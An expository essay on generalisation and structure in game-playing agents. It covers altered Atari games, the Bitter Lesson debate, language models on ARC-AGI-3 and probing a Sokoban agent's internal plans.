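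The other follow-up, *JAXtari* (October 2026), rewrites 45 Atari games from scratch instead of editing the memory of the originals. Researchers can therefore move Kangaroo's ladders, resize objects or change how a game gives rewards.

The researchers trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games, eight of which were not in the human comparison. Each agent trained for 10 million steps on the unaltered version of a game, then played altered versions without further training. Scores fell in most combinations of game and variation. In several games, the pixel agents failed even when the only change was a simplification or a difference in the objects' appearance.

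Agents also found the same shortcuts in the original and rewritten versions of some games, including Kangaroo, so the shortcuts are not specific to the old console software. However, the researchers warn that a policy trained on one version cannot be transferred directly to the other because of small differences between them.

These results are weaker evidence of shortcuts than the comparison with people, because the available variations are not all easier than the original games. Breakout can have a tiny paddle, and the enemies in Beam Rider can move twice as fast. One version of Asteroids penalises shooting, and an agent that earned points by shooting in training gets no sign that the reward has changed until it receives the penalty. The study had no human participants, so it has no independent check on which changes make a game harder.

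*JAXtari* acknowledges that some variations change the goal or the best strategy, which makes comparisons ambiguous. It recommends reporting changes to appearance, dynamics and reward separately, and distinguishing simplified games from harder ones. Its overall averages combine different kinds of change, so the results for individual variations are more useful for finding shortcuts.

The same group also developed HackAtari and SCoBots and ran the comparison with people. Tests by another group, with different agents and games, would better check the size of the drops and the SCoBots' advantage.

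Another missing experiment is to train pixel agents, object-list agents and SCoBots on the same mixture of altered games, then test them all on variations they had not encountered. Faster simulation makes this practical, since PPO agents can complete 100 million steps of a rewritten game on a single graphics processor in under an hour from pixels and in under 17 minutes from object lists. *JAXtari* proposes varying the games' appearance and dynamics during training as a remedy for shortcuts, but the agents in its robustness tests trained only on the ordinary versions.

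## Structure that networks learn without being given it

Sceptics of built-in structure have long recommended more varied training instead. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes their best-known argument. It concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

Sutton attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. During a single research project, the amount available hardly changes, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it do better. He gives the example of chess, where most researchers had built programs around human understanding of the game, but a program that relied on massive, deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

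Much of the structure in symbolic agents looks like the kind of knowledge he had in mind. Designers wrote BlendRL's predicates for each game, chose ORCA's anchors and divided Seaquest into skills for NEXUS. Each new game requires this work again, and the agent lacks whatever the designer leaves out, like the riverbanks in River Raid. IMPALA, which receives only pixels, still averaged above human level in altered games, and a plain network with the right inputs matched LEAPS's programs. On this view, researchers should invest in larger networks and more varied tasks, and let the networks learn whatever relations the tasks require.

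One reply is that the networks that benefit from more computation also have built-in structure. A convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere in an image, on the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears. Self-attention applies the same comparison to every pair of inputs. Neither design is specific to one game, so the history Sutton describes is better evidence against task-specific knowledge than against structure in general.

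The chess example also partly supports explicit structure. Searching ahead requires working out the position after each move, and programmers supplied the rules for that. The method that beat hand-written strategy therefore included an explicit world model.

Sutton's argument is about performance, so even if he is right, it gives no reason to expect that people will be able to understand what a large network learns. His argument also depends on enough experience to learn from, which is much easier to get in a simulator than with a real robot.

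### What varied training can do

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, tested how far an ordinary network could recombine what it had learned. Their agent had a convolutional network for images, a recurrent network for instructions, and a second recurrent network that combined their outputs. It had no object list or explicit relations.

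In a simulated 3D room, the agent learned to find every object in a set and to lift some of them. When told to lift the others, it succeeded almost every time. In a harder version, it learned to lift every object and to put some of them on a bed or a tray, and it placed the rest correctly more than 90% of the time. The researchers caution that control in this room was far simpler than in the real world, since the movements needed to lift an object did not depend on its shape.

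Negation was harder. The agent had to follow instructions such as "find a not box" in a room with two objects, where guessing would succeed half the time. After learning to negate six words, it was right only 40% of the time with new ones, so it tended to go to the object it should have avoided. Its accuracy rose to 60% with 40 training words and 78% with 100. Similarly, in Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, agents trained on more levels did better on unfamiliar layouts.

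How the agent sees its surroundings also matters. Hill and colleagues recreated the putting task as a grid world with ten objects. The agent practised putting only three of them on the bed, and the test used the other seven.

| Environment | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole grid, seen from above | 99% | 40% |
| Part of the grid, centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| 3D room | 99% | 63% |

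Centring the view accounted for most of the advantage of the 3D room, so some of the benefit of a "richer" environment came from a frame of reference that a designer can supply directly. ORCA also describes a scene relative to the player. Even so, 63% is far below what a rule with a variable, such as "put X on the bed", could achieve.

DeepMind took variety much further with its Adaptive Agent, or AdA. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes training it in a 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task could have its own rules for how objects interact. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they came close together. Such rules could be hidden from the agent, so that it had to discover them by experiment.

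The AdA agent had several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. Its memory carried over between attempts, and training rewarded it for using that memory well. An automatic curriculum selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. After training, AdA could improve at an unfamiliar task within minutes, about as fast as trained human players, without changing its weights. This is not quite zero-shot transfer, because the agent gets practice attempts at the new task.

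AdA is strong evidence that varied training can produce flexible behaviour, but it still relied on structure. A plain recurrent network failed to adapt in these tasks, while two designs with attention succeeded. The tasks consisted of predicates, such as `near(yellow sphere, black cube)`, and rules, and the agent received its goal and any visible rules in coded form. The designers had put the symbols into the training environment instead of the agent. The hand-written test tasks came from the same world, so AdA's results do not show how it would handle a task that that world's language of objects and rules cannot express.

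### Language models in unfamiliar games

By late 2026, language models had provided much stronger evidence for the argument from scale. These models learn from vast amounts of text and code and then play games that are new to them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the main test. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and has to work out the rules, the goal and the effects of its actions by playing. Later levels combine the rules in harder ways.

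The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number that people need on their first attempt. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula for a game with L levels:

score = Σ l · min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²) / (1 + 2 + … + L)

The sum covers the levels l that the agent completes, where h_l is the number of actions humans take and a_l is the number the agent takes. The score also cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. An agent that finishes a six-level game but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. An agent that matches people but completes only the first three levels scores 6/21, or 29%.

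In May 2026, two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Scores then rose rapidly. They depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model and determines what it can remember.

| Month | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | Official | 0.51% |
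| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.78% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | Official | 13.33% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | NOOA, with stored world models | 85.1% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | Schema, with world models as programs | 95.35% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard, keeps the model's notes | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter, keeps its reasoning state | 99.9% |
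| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |

In July, explicit world models seemed to be the deciding factor. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model decide which parts of the grid were objects, write the game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. This is close to WorldCoder's method, except that the model wasn't given a list of objects. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes the NOOA harness, whose agents stored working model code in 22 of the 25 public games. In one game, the agent checked a 42-action plan partway through by running twenty recorded frames through its code.

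Both July results come from public games, which harness designers can study in advance. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues also reran it with more reasoning effort and kept the better score. Memory also explains part of the improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 to keeping the model's earlier reasoning and condensing long histories.

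By September, a harness no longer had to make the model write programs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% with a harness that kept the model's reasoning state and condensed long conversations. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the December scores, including the first 100%.

ARC Prize observed that Astra nevertheless turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, expressed their mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning. Nobody had given it predicates for these games, which favours Sutton's side of the argument. But it produced descriptions much like those the 2016 proposal had called for, which suggests that explicit rules are useful even to a very general network. ARC Prize's observation does not establish how much the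 rules contributed to the score, which could be tested more directly by preventing the model from writing them.

Smaller models can benefit from explicit code too. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first mid-competition prize to Tufa Labs for a small open-source model that plays by writing and running programs. Tufa Labs later won the full competition with a score of 72.56%.

These models' training text contains many human descriptions of objects, rules and games, so people supplied much of the structure through the data. The test also measures how quickly a model learns a new game, so it does not directly show whether a policy trained on one version of a game would still work after changes like those in the altered Atari games.

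The results are less encouraging for interpretability. The standard harness carries forward notes selected by the model, while the Provider Adapter preserves a reasoning state that outsiders cannot read. At its best settings, GPT-6 Astra scored 37 percentage points higher with the unreadable state than with the notes. Even readable notes may omit what determined a move, and checking whether they do would require looking inside the network.

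### Finding a plan inside a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of a much smaller network that plays Sokoban to find out whether it learned to plan. The network is a *model-free* agent, meaning that its designers gave it neither a world model nor a planner.

The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. Its network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three recurrent layers that run three times before each move. Because the layers are convolutional, each stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The agent trained on 250 million moves. It received the contents of each square directly, so it did not face a difficult perception problem.

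Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would track, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. These values depend on future moves, so the researchers could determine them only by letting the agent finish the level.

They then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a concept from a network's activations. A probe computes a weighted sum for each of the five values and picks the largest, so a probe for one square needs only 160 weights. Probes trained on the agent's memory did far better than probes trained on the board, which suggests that the network had already computed the answers. The predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets when displayed across the board.

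A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the memory. They built levels with a short and a long route, in which the agent normally took the short one. To make it change its mind, they used the probe's own weights for each value:

new memory of a square = old memory + w

On squares along the short route, w was the probe's list of weights for "never". On the first square of the long route, it was the list for the direction the agent would have to take. A second set of levels repeated the test with two routes for a box. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

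| Change to the memory | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Changes made with random weights sometimes diverted the agent too, and their success rates varied greatly from one set of weights to another. The clearest result is therefore for the box's route in layer 3, where the probe weights succeeded 80.6% of the time and random weights almost never did. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan that the probes read from the memory also switched to the long route.

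Two other findings support the idea that the agent plans. When it had to stand still for five steps before moving, the plan in its memory became more accurate. During training, these extra steps began to help the agent solve more levels only once the probes could reliably decode its plans.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on difficult levels. Their probe for box movements was over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. Changing the network's memory to redirect a box worked 49.3% of the time on average, and 82.5% of the time when they counted a success in any alternative direction, leaving out moves that would obviously get the box stuck. The probe for the agent's own movements also predicted fairly well, but using it to change a move worked only 7.1% of the time on average, so a probe's accuracy did not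 reliably show whether the network relied on the information.

The agent also sometimes walked in circles early in a level. Its plan changed 60% faster during these detours than at other times, so the circling apparently gave it extra time to plan.

The two teams differed over whether the network searches, in the sense of comparing alternative plans. Bush and colleagues saw the network extend plans forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and replace plans that ran into a problem. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it compared the values of competing plans, although they had low confidence in this result.

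In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) largely resolved the disagreement by examining the network's weights. Each layer's memory consists of 32 *channels*, each with one number per square, and many of these channels represent the plan directly. If a "push right" channel is active at a box's square, the agent will push the box right from there.

The weights between channels extend the plan one square at a time, so a push to the right activates the next square to the right. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the path and erase it. If two plans would move a box in different directions from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Removing the connections responsible for this competition left both plans active.

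The network had therefore learned part of a transition model, including where a move leads and which moves are impossible. According to the theorems about capable agents, behaviour must reveal this kind of knowledge. Strengthening the plan-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 also enabled the agent to solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, counting the outer walls.

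The result also supports the reply to Sutton about built-in structure. Convolution reuses the same weights across the whole board, so the agent did not have to learn "one square to the right" separately for each part of it. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in another type of convolutional network and in an agent playing a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

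AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In 2022, McGrath and colleagues used probes to show that its network had come to represent many concepts that chess players use. In 2023, Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human experts might lack. Four grandmasters got better at solving positions based on these concepts after studying examples. A study of four people is limited evidence, but it shows that analysing a network can teach people something that nobody had thought to build into it.

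### Reading a policy or analysing a network

NUDGE's 16 rules for Seaquest take minutes to read, but people first had to supply the predicates and a way to detect the objects. The Sokoban agent needed no such preparation, and its performance was not reduced to make it readable. However, understanding it after training took several studies, including a manual inspection of every channel, although the network has only 1.29 million weights. Taufeeque and colleagues have since automated some of the labelling and found the same mechanisms in four more networks.

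The Sokoban network is also unusually convenient to analyse because its memory has the same layout as the board. Language models are far larger, and Taufeeque and colleagues note that existing explanations of them mostly cover simpler algorithms and that some apply only to a particular prompt.

The rules of a purely logical policy describe it completely, whereas hybrids such as BlendRL and NEXUS leave important decisions to networks. The account of the Sokoban agent is incomplete in a different way, because 21 of the agent's 96 channels have no known meaning. Wiping the stored values of the 59 channels that hold the plan reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, but wiping the other 37 still reduced it by 10.5%, so the plan does not account for all of the agent's performance.

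Faithfulness is easier to guarantee for rules, at least partly because the rule that selects an action is the reason for it, even if its symbols are misnamed. For a network, researchers have to show that their explanation matches the computation. Interventions using the earlier probe redirected the agent's own movements 20.7% of the time, even when any alternative direction counted as a success, while those using the channels found in 2025 worked 53.2% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

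People's choice of concepts limits both approaches. Bush and colleagues found the box plan because they guessed correctly what to look for, and their probes could have missed a plan in an unfamiliar form. But researchers tend to notice a wrong guess about a network when their predictions or interventions fail, whereas designers may not notice a misnamed symbol unless they test for it. For example, they could show a self-driving car a pedestrian and check that the symbol for a red light stays off.

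Programs written by language models combine some advantages of both approaches. The NOOA agents' stored code averages about 200 lines per game, so a person could read it. When an agent plans by running its code, its plans depend on what the code predicts. However, the code describes only how the agent expects the game to behave. The reasons the model wrote those rules, or pursued a particular goal, remain inside the network.
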